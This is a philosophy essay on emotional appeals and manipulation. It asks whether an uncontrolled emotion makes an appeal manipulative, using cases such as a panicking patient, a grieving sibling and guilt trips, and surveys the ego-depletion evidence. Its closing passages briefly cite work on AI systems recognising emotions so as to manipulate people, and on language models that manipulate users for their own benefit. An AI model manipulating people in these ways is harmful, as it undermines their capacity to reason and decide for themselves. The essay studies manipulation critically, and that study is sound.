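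The first premise is the weaker one. It is supported by the fact that it explains why there are no reasons for headaches, but that could also be explained another way. A headache isn't about anything, so nothing the sufferer learns could show it to be misplaced, whereas anger at a friend is about what he did and can turn out to be misplaced when the angry person learns more. If that is enough for there to be a reason against the anger, there can be such a reason even when the angry person couldn't have deliberated his way out of it.

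### Responding to reasons without deliberating

Silva takes this alternative view. She thinks that having an emotion means taking a stance on its object, much as believing a proposition means taking a stance on it, except that the emotional stance consists in feeling a certain way. Facts can count for or against the stance directly, whether or not the person reflects on them. Only facts that bear on whether the emotion fits can count, so the fact that your anger would frighten a friend into being punctual doesn't justify it.

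Silva contrasts her view with earlier accounts by Karen Jones, Christine Tappolet and Peter Goldie, who also think that people can respond to reasons through their emotions without deliberating. They attribute this ability to the person's habits. On their accounts, a person guided by an emotion is responding to reasons if she would not have relied on it had she had reason to think it was misleading her. She need not check the emotion at the time. A walker who runs from a bear meets the condition if she would have stopped to look again had she remembered that the park keeps a fibreglass bear near the entrance. She might also have reason to distrust the way her fear arose, for instance because she had taken a drug that makes people fearful.

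Silva objects that this condition excludes some emotions that do respond to reasons. Huckleberry Finn, in Mark Twain's novel, judges that he should turn in his friend Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but doesn't because he loves and respects Jim. Many philosophers think Huck responds to a good reason here, although he acts against his own judgment. But his judgment seems to give him a reason to distrust his feelings, and a person with the right habits would then stop and reconsider. If Huck did, he would probably side with what he had always believed.

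Jones replies that the judgment, rather than the feeling, may deserve distrust. If Huck's habits of self-criticism were working as they should, he would doubt what he had learned about slavery before he doubted his friendship. Silva points out that, on this view, the same habits must be working well for Huck's feelings to count as responding to reasons, but badly for him to have kept the judgment. She makes a similar point about what Alison Jaggar calls outlaw emotions, which clash with a person's whole outlook. A housewife who sincerely believes in her role and takes pride in it may one day feel angry that she is confined to the home. Her anger may be a response to something real even if she dismisses it.

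Silva seems right that an emotion can respond to a reason even when the person distrusts the emotion, but this doesn't show that the person has control over it. Huck's affection may respond to what is good about Jim even if Huck could not have resisted it. The gasping patient's terror also responds to a real danger. The condition that Jones, Tappolet and Goldie propose concerns whether a person would stop relying on an emotion if she had grounds to, so it is more useful as an account of control than of reasons.

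Huck's case also shows why we shouldn't equate self-control with doing what one has judged best. Jones thinks that a person who acts on an emotion against her judgment can sometimes show a greater commitment to reason than she would by obeying the judgment. An emotion can also help someone carry out a decision. A smoker who has resolved to refuse cigarettes may manage it at a party because he is afraid for his lungs. It would be odd to say that his fear made him less in control of himself.

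### What people can do about an emotion

Psychologists who research emotional control mostly study what people can do to influence their feelings. In Big Questions Online's *Can We Control Our Emotions?*, the psychologist James Gross says he thinks people can influence which emotions they have, when they have them, and how they experience and express them, although nobody can simply will herself to feel love. He suggests that people who doubt we have any control think of emotions as arising out of the blue. He prefers the word "regulate" because "control" makes many people think of suppression. Regulation includes strengthening unpleasant emotions, as athletes do when they make themselves angry before a match, and damping down a good mood to comfort a discouraged friend.

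In Gross's model, an emotion develops in steps. A person is in a situation, attends to part of it and evaluates that part, and this evaluation changes her feelings, behaviour and physiology. She can intervene at each step, which gives five families of strategies. The table applies them to a smoker who expects his doctor to frighten him.

| Family of strategies | What the person tries to change | What the smoker might do |
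|---|---|---|
| Situation selection | Which situations he gets into | Cancel the appointment |
| Situation modification | The situation he is in | Ask the doctor to put the photographs away |
| Attentional deployment | What he attends to | Look out of the window while she talks |
| Cognitive change | How he thinks about the situation | Tell himself that he has found out in time to do something |
| Response modulation | The response that is already under way | Slow his breathing, or hide the fact that he is trembling |

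Cancelling the appointment might spare the smoker his fear, but it would be a bad mistake. So a person can regulate an emotion successfully without responding well to reasons. Similarly, Gross says that people can use their thinking to put off changes they need to make in a marriage or a job. If the smoker talks himself out of a fear that fits his condition, he has moderated it, but not because he had any reason to think it was excessive.

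Gross reports an experiment that compared two of these strategies. Participants watched films that arouse negative emotions. Some responded naturally, some were told to think about the films differently, as a scientist might, and others were told to hide whatever they felt. Psychologists call thinking about the films differently reappraisal, a form of cognitive change, and hiding one's feelings suppression, a form of response modulation. Only reappraisal made people feel less negative. Suppression increased their blood pressure response to the films.

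This is evidence that people can moderate an unpleasant emotion by thinking differently about its object, at least when somebody tells them how. It doesn't show how much they can moderate it, since Gross gives the direction of the differences but not their size. Watching a distressing film also isn't much like hearing that you have lung disease. A viewer can watch the film with a scientist's detachment because nothing in her own life depends on it, but a patient who is equally detached may fail to take in what the doctor is telling him.

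The result for suppression also gives reason not to judge a person's control by his appearance. The smoker may sit quietly and nod while he is as frightened as ever. He has controlled his expression, which is a kind of control over behaviour, but his fear may still determine what he does with the form. Even a careful doctor could be mistaken in concluding from his composure that he is thinking calmly.

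People can also get better at regulating their emotions. Gross says that young children first learn that they don't have to show what they feel, and later that how they think about a situation affects their emotions. He adds that children whose parents help them with this have a much easier time later. Adults can learn too. In one study of married couples, researchers gave half of them a 21-minute intervention that instructed them to use reappraisal in difficult conversations with each other. These couples were more satisfied with their marriages than the others. This is indirect evidence of control, because a marriage may improve for reasons other than better emotional control, but it suggests that at least some of the skill can be taught.

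People don't always use their ability to control an emotion. Gross and his colleagues found that men and women are equally capable of suppressing their emotions when asked to, although men on average report doing it more often. Ingrid's colleague might be able to calm himself as well as she can but never think of trying, so his panic doesn't show that he couldn't have done anything about it.

### Heated moments and vulnerable people

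According to Gross, strategies that intervene early generally work better than those that come later. Once an impulse has reached its full strength, he says, people can only try to deal with its effects. The doctor's timing therefore matters a great deal. A patient who gets his figures in a letter can put it down, go for a walk and read it again with his wife. If he hears the same figures while he is gasping, he can't leave or easily think about anything else. He can't slow his breathing either, because his breathing is the problem.

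An influencer can remove the early options deliberately. Sobek (2014), in *Problém emoční manipulace* (The Problem of Emotional Manipulation), discusses American laws that require doctors to offer a woman an ultrasound image of the fetus before an abortion. If she can refuse the offer, she still chooses whether to be in the situation. Sobek then imagines that she can avoid the image only by closing her eyes, and the sound of the heartbeat only by covering her ears. She now has to deal with her feelings in the room, while someone waits for her decision. She has lost the choice of when to look, even if, as an opponent of abortion might reply, she is closing her eyes to the truth.

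Some people have less control over their emotions to begin with. Sobek says that manipulation may consist in getting a person to act impulsively, reflexively or automatically, and gives the example of provoking a hot-tempered man with a rude gesture. Most people would be annoyed and keep walking, but the hot-tempered man may hit someone before he has considered whether he wants to. He may agree afterwards that the insult was trivial, and he could have said so that morning, but he was unable to use that knowledge when he was provoked.

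This is a problem for the condition that Jones, Tappolet and Goldie propose. A person has to notice that she has reason to distrust her emotion, and anger or panic may prevent her from noticing. An angry driver who gets out of his car to fight another motorist has good reasons to distrust his anger, but he may be too angry to think of them. Thinking it over calmly the next day can't settle whether he had control, because it may then seem obvious that he could have stayed in the car, even if he was too angry to do so at the time.

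A loss of control can also be brief. In another of Sobek's examples, a young man too shy to put his arms around a girl takes her to a horror film, hoping that she will jump into his arms. When she jumps, she hardly decides to do it, but a second later she can sit up again, and whether she does may be entirely up to her. The doctor's patient may likewise lose control for ten minutes and be able to reconsider in the evening. If the form takes effect only when he posts it, those ten minutes matter much less than they would if his signature were final.

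Influencers can change how much control someone has, as well as exploit his lack of it. A truth drug, which Sobek considers an especially crude form of interference, directly lowers a suspect's self-control. But a doctor can help her patient regain control by giving him oxygen and sitting with him until he can speak, before telling him the figures. Sobek suggests that a doctor who puts a patient's odds soothingly, as the surgeon did, may likewise be trying to let him think calmly.

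### Drawing the line

"Controlled emotion" and "uncontrolled emotion" don't seem to be established terms in the philosophy of manipulation. The distinction combines the debates about reasons and regulation with several related ideas. Sobek's remark about impulsive and automatic action and Rudinow's idea of a weakness that leaves someone unable to resist are among the closest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen proposes that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing the influencer as operating a person like a mechanism, and Michael Cholbi suggests that manipulation can wear down a person's resistance to temptation.

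An emotion passes the control test if the person can either moderate it or decline to act on it in the light of reasons. The other three of the five kinds of control don't matter to the test. She need not have chosen the emotion, since people hardly ever do, and requiring it would make almost every emotion uncontrolled. The emotion need not disappear when she learns that it is mistaken. She also need not have been able to avoid the situation earlier, because the test concerns what she could do at the time. Ingrid's fear is recalcitrant and she never chose it, but it is controlled because she can calm herself a little and can get on the plane.

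The word "could" still needs explaining. Eliminativists say that there is a good sense in which someone can do a thing if nothing but her desires prevents it. That sense may suit their argument, but here it would count too many emotions as controlled. Fear works largely by making people want to escape. The gasping patient would put down the pen if he didn't want relief so badly, so by this standard even his blind panic would be under control.

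A more helpful test is how he would respond to a reason. Suppose a nurse mentions, as he reaches for the form, that the course clashes with his radiotherapy and that he could join a different one on Monday. He has some control over what his fear makes him do if he would stop and ask about Monday, but very little if he would sign anyway because he has hardly heard her. The reason has to be an ordinary one that bears on the decision. He would probably drop the pen if she shouted that the building was on fire, but that would only show that one fear can displace another.

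On this approach control comes in degrees, because some people would stop for a minor objection and others only for a serious one. Even eliminativists, who deny that anyone has deliberative control over emotions, accept that some emotions are harder to shed than others, and that the difficulty also depends on the situation and the person. They point out that people with persistent shame or self-loathing may need psychotherapy to change how they respond. Such a person may be able to change her shame over a year but not in an afternoon. She may also be able to go to work despite her shame, but be unable to stop herself apologising to everyone there.

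Any line between controlled and uncontrolled emotions will therefore be somewhat arbitrary, and an influencer will often have to guess which side her target is on. A doctor who has known her patient for years can guess better than a stranger. Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that AI systems that accurately recognise and predict emotions would make manipulation possible. But even the patient may not know how much control he has, and if he signs without hesitating, nobody may ever find out whether he would have stopped for the nurse.

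## Whether lack of control makes an appeal manipulative

Suppose we knew that the gasping patient would not have stopped for the nurse. He could neither calm himself nor keep his fear from moving the pen, so his terror was uncontrolled. Many people would then say that the doctor manipulated him, although everything she told him was true. The reasoning behind this verdict might go as follows:

1. Persuasion leaves the target able to weigh the appeal and turn it down.
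2. An uncontrolled emotion removes that ability while it lasts.
3. So an appeal that works through an uncontrolled emotion is not persuasion.
4. An emotional appeal that is neither persuasion nor coercion is manipulation.
5. Therefore, unless it is coercion, an appeal that works through an uncontrolled emotion is manipulation.

The second premise follows almost directly from the definition of an uncontrolled emotion. The fourth premise is less secure. A father sings to his screaming toddler until she is calm enough to let him fasten her seat belt. She can't control what she feels, and he is neither persuading nor coercing her, but it would be strange to say that he is manipulating her. A defender could limit the premise to people who would otherwise have been able to weigh the appeal, which would exclude the toddler but still cover the patient.

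The argument shows at most that lack of control is enough to make an appeal manipulative. The control test also implies that an appeal is not manipulative if the target could have controlled the emotion. The reasoning is that someone who acts on a feeling she could have set aside has made her own decision.

### Playing on a weakness

Rudinow's account comes closest to the control test, because it counts pressure as manipulative only when it plays on a supposed weakness. In one of his examples, which Bělohrad recounts in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, a wife tells her husband that she wants him to stay at home and tries to arouse him, certain that he will not be able to resist.

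Sexual desire may not strictly be an emotion, but the case suits the control test because the other explanations barely apply. The wife hides nothing. She makes staying at home more pleasant and doesn't threaten to make going out unpleasant. A man's desire for his wife isn't unfitting either. If she is manipulating him, the obvious explanation is that she has chosen something he can't refuse.

Bělohrad, who thinks that all manipulation conceals the manipulator's intentions, says that the wife can be open about hers because she is certain of the result. That explains why she doesn't need to hide anything, but not why she would still be a manipulator if she is open. Noggle hesitates to call Rudinow's cases manipulation at all. In these cases, he says, one person gets another into a position with very few options, and he suggests "maneuvering" or "railroading" as a better word.

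If the husband enjoys the attention and then goes out as planned, his wife was wrong about him, but she still tried to manipulate him under Rudinow's definition, because it includes the word "supposed." The simple control test depends on what the husband could actually do, so on that test she did nothing manipulative.

### Degrees of resistance

Faden, Beauchamp and King place influences on a continuum from fully controlling to fully noncontrolling, as Saghai (2013) explains in *Salvaging the concept of nudge*. On their view, coercion is always controlling, persuasion never is, and the influences in between can be either, depending on how hard they are to resist.

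This gives the control test less support than one might expect. In their example of the intimidating physician, the patient could have refused the drug, yet they still count the case as manipulation. According to *Between Reason and Coercion* (Blumenthal-Barby 2012), they think some manipulation is compatible with autonomous action. They use resistibility to judge how far an influence threatens a person's autonomy, not to decide whether it is manipulative.

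Joel Feinberg's version of the scale raises a different problem. His "spectrum of force", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, runs from compulsion through coercion, coercive pressure and manipulation to persuasion, enticement and simple requests. Manipulation comes fairly low on it. But the control test reserves the word for appeals that the target can't resist, and these seem to belong near the top. In one respect the gasping patient is worse off than a man facing an armed robber, who can at least consider refusing. A defender can reply, following Raz, that only coercion changes a person's options, so coercion and manipulation differ in method and not in strength. That is reasonable, but it means giving up the idea of a single scale.

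The ability to resist also varies from person to person. Faden and Beauchamp accept this, but for public policy they prefer to ask what an average or reasonable person could resist. A photograph on a cigarette packet may send one smoker in ten thousand into a panic. If we judge by each smoker's own ability to resist, the health ministry manipulates only her, whereas if we judge by the average smoker's, it manipulates no one. The second verdict seems more sensible, because the ministry doesn't know how she in particular will react. The average person is a poor standard for a doctor who knows that her patient panics easily, since she can't excuse herself by pointing out that most patients don't.

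Saghai asks when a nudge, which steers people's choices without removing any option, leaves them free to choose. He distinguishes an influence that someone can resist from one that she can resist without effort. To resist without effort, she must be able to notice the pressure and inhibit the impulse it triggers, and nothing in her circumstances may significantly undermine either ability. Panic clearly interferes with her ability to inhibit the impulse, and often with her ability to notice the pressure.

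The control test is lenient because it requires only that the target could resist at all. A patient who could refuse to sign only by sitting through ten minutes of agony would count as in control. But Saghai's standard of effortless resistance would be too strict here, because people need some effort to resist almost any strong emotion, as Ingrid does when she boards her plane every month.

Blumenthal-Barby objects to resistibility for another reason. When someone conceals an option or uses a subconscious cue, the worry is that the target didn't know what was happening, not that the influence was too strong for her. De Marco and Douglas have a counterexample to the claim that nobody can easily resist an influence she can't detect, which might otherwise bring such cases under the control test. Giovanni nudges Liliana towards a chocolate pudding and takes great care that she won't find out.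 She feels tempted, but she thinks about her diet and easily resists, taking the salad without knowing that anybody was behind the temptation. If Giovanni was trying to manipulate her, as his precautions suggest, he was using an influence she could control.

### Motives that people never chose

Eric Cave's work seems to give the control test more support. In *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation*, Cave (2014) discusses the pickup artist Ross Jeffries, who asks a waitress questions that bring back past feelings of sexual attraction. He uses a hypnotic technique to link these feelings to certain gestures and objects, which he then uses to attach the feelings to himself. He gives her no reason, good or bad, to want him. Cave thinks Jeffries wrongs her because people should not undermine one another's capacity to reflect on their motives and to keep or change them as a result.

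Cave's principle resembles the control test, but it concerns how the waitress came to be attracted to Jeffries, while the control test concerns what she can do once she is. She may find that she is attracted to him and still be perfectly able to go home alone.

Lack of control and manipulation also don't coincide in another of Cave's cases. Pat has doubts about staying with Sam and resolves to abstain from sex for a month to get some perspective. Sam, who dislikes this plan, smiles, gazes and touches until Pat's arousal temporarily overwhelms the resolution. Cave finds this seduction unsavoury, but he concedes that his principle doesn't explain why, because Sam only strengthens a desire that Pat already had. He concludes that explaining what is wrong with such seductions may take several accounts.

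The control test easily counts Pat's case as manipulation, because Sam wanted Pat to give in and produced a desire that Pat could not resist at that moment. This gives the test an advantage over Cave's principle in judging emotional appeals. Most of them also strengthen something the target already feels, such as a fear of illness or love for a parent, and Cave's principle would not count many of them as manipulative.

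Barton (2017), in *Seduction, Rationality, and Willpower*, questions Cave's approach on different grounds, arguing that no cognitive capacity is intrinsically rational. If that is right, asking what Pat was able to do may be more useful than asking whether Sam engaged the right capacity in Pat.

### Wearing people down

An influencer might also weaken a person's control in advance. Cholbi (2014), in *The implications of ego depletion for the ethics and politics of manipulation*, bases this suggestion on the theory of ego depletion, according to which willpower is a limited resource and each use leaves less for the next. Manipulators could therefore design surroundings that deplete people's willpower and then put temptation in front of them.

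*Manipulation, character, and ego depletion* (Brooks, 2017) describes Cholbi's example of a supermarket shopper who has decided, all things considered, to avoid chocolate and cigarettes. After an hour of comparing prices, recipes and nutritional information, he finds both beside the checkout and buys them. Cholbi calls this ambient manipulation, because whoever arranged the shop doesn't have to be there. Cholbi also thinks that ego depletion produces desires that keep the shopper from recognising what he had decided, so he does more than give in.

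Someone could do the same with an emotion. A husband who wants his wife to feel guilty about a holiday could wait to raise the subject until she has spent the whole day on their tax return.

Brooks points out that if depletion makes deliberate action harder in general, the tired shopper should have trouble doing anything deliberate, so Cholbi still has to explain why the shopper acts on the very desires he meant to resist. Brooks also disputes Cholbi's claim that such cases leave little room for character. In Aristotle's terms, a temperate man would not want the cigarettes however tired he was, while an incontinent man, who regularly acts on his desires against his better judgment, would be acting in character when he bought them. This seems right, but it doesn't clear the shop of manipulation, because a man can act in character and still be unable to stop himself, and a manipulator who knows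 his character can plan accordingly.

The psychological evidence is a more serious worry. Roy Baumeister and colleagues introduced ego depletion in 1998, and in 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues combined nearly 200 studies and found a substantial average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. Evan Carter and Michael McCullough then found problems with how that average had been produced. In 2016 Hagger led a joint test in which many laboratories ran the same experiment, and the average effect was close to zero. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues published another large joint test in 2021 that also found little effect. *Is ego depletion real* (2018) compares the field to a comfortable house where the residents have discovered cracks, and some want to move out at once while others want more information first.

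Mental effort may still have some effect. *Strong effort manipulations reduce response caution* (Inzlicht 2019) reports a preregistered, redesigned version of the experiment, in which people responded less cautiously after strong effort. That isn't quite what Cholbi needs, because a person who takes less care over an answer may still be able to take more care.

Chislenko thinks that doubts about replication matter but should not stop philosophers from exploring the ethics of willpower. Cholbi's moral claim is conditional, so it doesn't depend on the experiments: if somebody deliberately wears down another person's control and then exploits the result, that looks like manipulation. Some ways of doing this don't depend on ego depletion, such as getting someone drunk, or keeping a sect's newcomers awake for two nights before asking them to commit themselves. But Cholbi also wanted to say something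 about ordinary shops, poverty and injustice. Without better evidence, nobody can assume that an hour of comparing prices leaves a shopper unable to refuse a bar of chocolate, and the cases that remain are mostly ones that people already objected to.

### News of a death, news of a fire

The main difficulty for the control test is that the truth can cause emotions nobody could control. A police officer tells a woman that her son has died. She can't control her grief, and for some hours it may determine everything she does. The officer has not manipulated her. A defender of the test can reply that the officer wasn't appealing to her emotions. He told her because she had a right to know, and he wasn't using her grief to get her to do anything.

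This is harder to say about a fire warning. An usher sees flames behind the stage and shouts a warning, counting on fear to make the audience leave. Most of them keep some control, since they would stop if someone shouted back that the flames were part of the play. But one man is so terrified that he wouldn't hear. By the control test, the usher has manipulated this man but not the others, although he gave them all the same true warning for the same reason.

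A defender might say that the terrified man was responding to an excellent reason, so the usher did persuade him. Silva's view that an emotion can respond to reasons without deliberation would support this. But then the argument's first premise is false, because the usher persuaded a man who couldn't turn the appeal down. The doctor could use the same reply, since her patient's lungs really were in danger and he too was responding to an excellent reason.

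News of a death can also be an appeal to emotion. If Anna rings her brother to tell him that their mother has died, knowing that grief will put him on the next train home, she isn't manipulating him. She would be manipulating him if she then asked him to sign over his share of their mother's house because she expected him to agree to anything while grieving. His grief is equally uncontrolled in both cases, so lack of control can't be what distinguishes them.

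### Guilt after a month's thought

The control test also misses some cases of manipulation. Helen arrived late to visit her father on the evening he died of a heart attack. Her uncle knows from the doctors that nobody could have saved her father, but he tells Helen that her father would be alive if she had come on time. He wants her to turn down a job abroad and run the family shop. Helen is sad but not distraught. She puts her guilt out of her mind at work, talks to friends and spends a month considering what she owes her family before turning down the job.

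Most people would say that the appeal Helen's uncle made was obviously manipulative, but by the control test it was not, because she could have declined to act on her guilt. The fact that she made her own decision doesn't show that the appeal wasn't manipulative. Someone who is tricked into buying a forged painting after thinking about it for a month also makes their own decision.

Rudinow could answer that the uncle deceived Helen, and his definition covers deception separately. This answer gives the right result, but it doesn't use the idea of control, and it depends on the lie. The uncle might instead admit that nobody could have saved her father, but insist that any decent daughter would feel guilty about being late, and keep insisting until Helen agrees. If he doesn't believe this himself, he still seems to be manipulating her, even though she has all the medical facts.

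A defender of the test could also reply that Helen wasn't in control, because she didn't know what the doctors had said. But if a friend had told her, she would have stopped feeling guilty and taken the job, and controlling an emotion just means responding to reasons in this way. If the defender insisted that control also requires having the relevant facts, the test would become a requirement that people's emotions rest on true beliefs, which is one of Noggle's norms.

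Saghai's discussion of nudges helps explain why the test fails here. He defines an easily resistible influence as one that the target could oppose without effort if she didn't want to go along with it. He adds that the definition doesn't apply when an influencer forms someone's preferences from scratch, because she has no earlier preference to resist with. Helen did have an earlier preference, but her uncle changed her mind about what she ought to do rather than overpowering it. After that she had no wish to resist, so a test that depends on a struggle between a person and her emotion misses this kind of manipulation.

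### Adding conditions

The control test could clear the usher by requiring that the influencer chose the appeal because the target would be unable to resist it. This returns the test to Rudinow's account and handles several cases well. The usher shouted because there was a fire. The wife chose seduction because it was certain to work, and Anna, in the version with the house, chose her moment for the same reason. The amended test also distinguishes a doctor who waits for a day when her patient is gasping from one who happens to get the patient's results on such a day and tells him at once.

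But people sometimes have good reasons for choosing an appeal that nobody can resist. A firefighter finds a man sitting dazed on a smoky staircase. She screams that he is about to burn to death, because she knows that only terror will get him moving. She chooses this method because he can't resist it, yet it would be odd to accuse her of manipulation. Choosing an irresistible appeal doesn't explain Helen's case either, since her uncle never supposed that her guilt was irresistible.

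The firefighter had no time for anything gentler. This suggests a different requirement, that an appeal is manipulative only if the influencer passed over a calmer way of making the same point. The doctor did, since she could have given her patient oxygen and waited until he could talk. Considerate people routinely take steps like this, as when a police officer asks a mother to sit down before he tells her about her son.

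The condition that a calmer way of making the point was available would excuse some people because they have no point to make. Suppose a man wants his friend's money and can offer no reason why she should give it to him, so he terrifies her with a story about her health until she writes a cheque. He had no point that he could have made more calmly. One could add a clause about such people, but the condition would still seem to belong to the evaluation question. An interrogator who has only minutes to find a bomb may have no gentler method available, and that may justify him in manipulating the prisoner, but it doesn't mean that he isn't manipulating her. Passing over a calmer way can also be clumsy rather than manipulative, as when a nervous junior doctor blurts out a diagnosis in a corridor without meaning to exploit anyone's panic.

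A defender of the test could instead require the emotion to be unfitting as well as uncontrolled. The test would then count no innocent person as a manipulator, because terror is fitting in a fire and grief is fitting after a death. Nor would we need to know why the influencer chose one method over another. But the gasping patient's terror is also fitting, given his danger, so his doctor would no longer count as a manipulator, and her case was the main reason for considering control. Anna would not count as one either when she asks for the house, since her brother's grief is fitting, and Helen's uncle still would not, because Helen's guilt, though unfitting, was under her control. If either condition were enough by itself, the uncle would count as a manipulator, but so would the usher.

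Once the test includes fit, a control requirement can change the verdict only when an emotion is unfitting but the target could have controlled it. Examples are Helen's guilt and the mild, groundless worry that a salesman stirs up in a customer about her roof, which she shrugs off on the way home. Under the control requirement, neither appeal is manipulative, because the target could have resisted. That verdict is wrong, because in both cases the influencer tried to make someone feel what she had no reason to feel.

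The remaining cases are the doctor and Anna, whose targets have fitting emotions. Noggle's norm about attention accounts for most of what is objectionable in their conduct. The doctor picks a moment when her patient will be too frightened to think about anything else, including that the course clashes with his radiotherapy. Anna wants her brother to be too sad to think about what the house is worth. Both are trying to keep a relevant fact out of someone's mind, and an emotion that person can't control is a very effective way to do it. It isn't the only way, since Jack did much the same to Jill with a worry she could probably have set aside.

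There may still be a case that only control can explain. Suppose the course is free, close to the patient's home and doesn't clash with anything. He is rightly thinking about his lungs, and there is no relevant fact for him to overlook. The doctor has chosen her moment purely so that he won't be able to refuse. The wife in Rudinow's example is in the same position if her husband had no better plans for the evening. Noggle might call this railroading, and ordinary usage doesn't seem to settle whether it is also manipulation. But the patient could fairly complain that the doctor arranged for him to have no say, even though his fear and his focus were both appropriate.

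Faden, Beauchamp and King were writing about informed consent, where resistibility matters whether or not the doctor's conduct counts as manipulation. If a patient couldn't have refused, his signature is poor evidence that he agrees. This is just as true if the doctor accidentally gave him the news on a bad day. In either case, she ought to ask him again when he is calmer.

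## Whether benefit to the person decides the matter

Barnhill's intuitions about manipulation depend partly on whether the person controls the emotion, but she thinks self-interest explains why. In an example she stresses is fictional, Karl Rove, an adviser to President George W. Bush, thinks re-election would be good for Bush but worries that he isn't motivated enough. Bush went to Yale and feels intense malice towards people who went to Princeton, so Rove reminds him that his likely opponent went there. Barnhill thinks Rove is manipulating Bush if this malice is a hot emotion that Bush doesn't fully control, but not if it is a settled part of his personality that he keeps under control.

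Barnhill goes further than a defender of the control test would and asks why control matters. She answers that a politician who acts on a cold rivalry is likely to benefit from it, while one who acts in a rage usually isn't. On her view, a lack of control counts towards manipulation because it tends to be bad for the person who lacks it.

### From Noggle's definition to Barnhill's

Barnhill accepts most of Noggle's account but thinks it counts too many cases as manipulation. In another of her cases, Rove tells Bush that decisions that look tough, such as invading Iraq, will get him re-elected, and Bush makes them for that reason. A president who starts a war to keep his job is far too self-interested and feels too little guilt and compassion, and Barnhill supposes that Rove knows this. On Noggle's account Rove would be a manipulator, but to her he seems only to be giving advice. She does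 call it manipulation when Dick Cheney gets Bush to make the same decisions by flattering his image of himself as a cowboy.

She compares Rove's advice with the guilt trip about Brazil. Janice feels too much guilt and gives up something she wanted, while Bush feels too little guilt and pursues what he wants too eagerly. Both fall short of an ideal, but only Janice seems to be a victim of manipulation.

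Barnhill rejects an amendment requiring that manipulation make people act against their own best interests. Her counterexample is a stubborn patient who won't take his heart medicine until a nurse flirtatiously asks whether he is going to make her beg. He smiles and takes it. Barnhill thinks the nurse manipulated him, even though he is better off. She next considers exempting any appeal that makes people more self-interested, but this doesn't distinguish hot malice from cold malice.

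She therefore asks whether people who fall short in a particular way typically suffer for it. She adds a clause about the circumstances because of a final case, in which Rove is secretly working for Bush's opponent. Rove provokes Bush's cold malice before a debate because he knows that voters will notice it and stop supporting Bush. The malice usually helps Bush, but this time it will hurt him, and Rove does seem to be manipulating him.

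In the wording that Barnhill published in 2014, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, an influencer manipulates a target when these conditions hold:

1. The influencer directly influences the target's beliefs, desires or emotions.
2. As a result, the target falls short of the ideals for them.
3. The target falls short in a way that typically goes against her self-interest, or that will probably go against it in the circumstances.

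Barnhill's earlier draft also requires the influencer to act intentionally and accept the ideals in question. The word "directly" excludes drugs, so a father who secretly gives his daughter ecstasy to make her more agreeable isn't manipulating her. The draft also excludes simple lies and intimidation, though Barnhill admits readers may find these exclusions ad hoc. Her example of intimidation is a stranger at a clearance sale who glares at you until you let go of a coat, though you don't believe he would hurt you. If she is right, the doctor who lets her patient see her anger may be intimidating him without manipulating him, which is the opposite of what Faden, Beauchamp and King say about their physician.

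### What "typically" does

Because of the word "typically", the definition depends mainly on how people generally fare when they fall short in a certain way, and much less on how this target fared. The heart patient benefited from the nurse's flirting. But he settled a medical question by pleasing someone he found attractive, and people who do that will presumably often regret it. One good result therefore doesn't rule out manipulation.

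Barnhill also describes manipulation as getting people to succumb to weaknesses, which are traits that tend to make people fall short of ideals in ways that don't serve their interests. Vanity and a readiness to feel guilty are weaknesses in this sense. Bush's cold malice is normally a strength, but it is a weakness in front of voters who dislike it.

The definition doesn't specify how to describe the way someone falls short, and it is hard to know which description to use. The heart patient could be described as doing what a nurse wanted, which typically serves patients, since nurses usually want them to take useful medicine. He could also be described as doing what an attractive person wanted, which probably doesn't typically serve them. Excessive fear of illness raises the same difficulty, because it sends some people to the doctor in good time and only keeps others awake at night.

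Dunstan thinks Noggle's account doesn't need to appeal to self-interest. An adviser might find the president's rivalry with Princeton childish but consider it acceptable in a man like him. She would then not be moving his emotions away from what she considers ideal, so she wouldn't be manipulating him. This defence is risky because people who profit from someone's faults can easily persuade themselves that the faults are acceptable in that person.

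Dunstan's other argument is better. Suppose the adviser falsely says that the opponent went to Princeton. The president still gains from his malice, but Dunstan thinks the adviser is now manipulating him. Barnhill could reply that a simple lie isn't manipulation, but the adviser could instead mention how many Princeton graduates work for the opponent and let the president wrongly conclude that the opponent went there too. If that is manipulation, Barnhill has to say that false beliefs typically harm the people who hold them, even though this one helps the president. That is plausible, but then her condition makes little difference for beliefs. It matters mostly for attitudes such as greed and malice, which can benefit the person who has them at other people's expense.

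### Against the target's will

In *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), the political theorist Robert Goodin defines manipulation without mentioning the target's interests. According to Noggle's survey of political manipulation, Goodin asks whether an interference is deceptive and whether it goes against the target's putative will, which is the decision she would have made if nobody had interfered.

What someone would have decided can easily differ from what is good for her. The heart patient's putative will is not to take his medicine, so the nurse acts against it while serving his interests. A man who encourages a friend to gamble away her savings, when she was going to do so anyway, harms her without acting against her putative will.

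Noggle objects that many manipulative appeals to emotion aren't deceptive. The condition about the target's will has a different weakness. It excludes only influence that doesn't change the target's decision, and Noggle points out that rational persuasion also gets people to do things they weren't initially inclined to do. Suppose the smoker had privately decided that morning to stop, and his doctor, who doesn't know this, falsely tells him that he has a year to live. He stops, as he was already going to. She has told the same lie for the same reason as before, but on Goodin's test she has at most tried to manipulate him.

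A person's will can also change from one day to the next. In an example from the Stanford entry, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and Irving uses some manipulative tactic to keep her away. He acts against what she would otherwise do tonight but in support of what she decided when she was thinking clearly. He therefore meets Goodin's condition about her will only if we go by what she would do tonight rather than by her earlier decision.

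### Who gains, and who approves

People often suspect manipulation when the influencer stands to gain. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that manipulators usually, though not always, pursue their own interests. One exception it gives is parents who manipulate their children into eating vegetables by promising rewards. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts an AI system's communication as manipulative only if the system benefits. It acknowledges that this condition isn't standard for human manipulators, because it isn't always clear what counts as a benefit to them.

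The doctor who lies to her patient for his own good shows why the definition of manipulation shouldn't require the manipulator to gain. If her satisfaction when he recovers counts as a gain, then nearly everyone who succeeds in influencing someone gains, and the condition excludes hardly anybody. If only money or power counts, she gains nothing and can't be a manipulator. Gain is better treated as evidence of manipulation. A doctor who earns a fee for each enrolment has a motive to exaggerate, but she may still tell the truth. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) leaves out who gains and defines harmful manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason.

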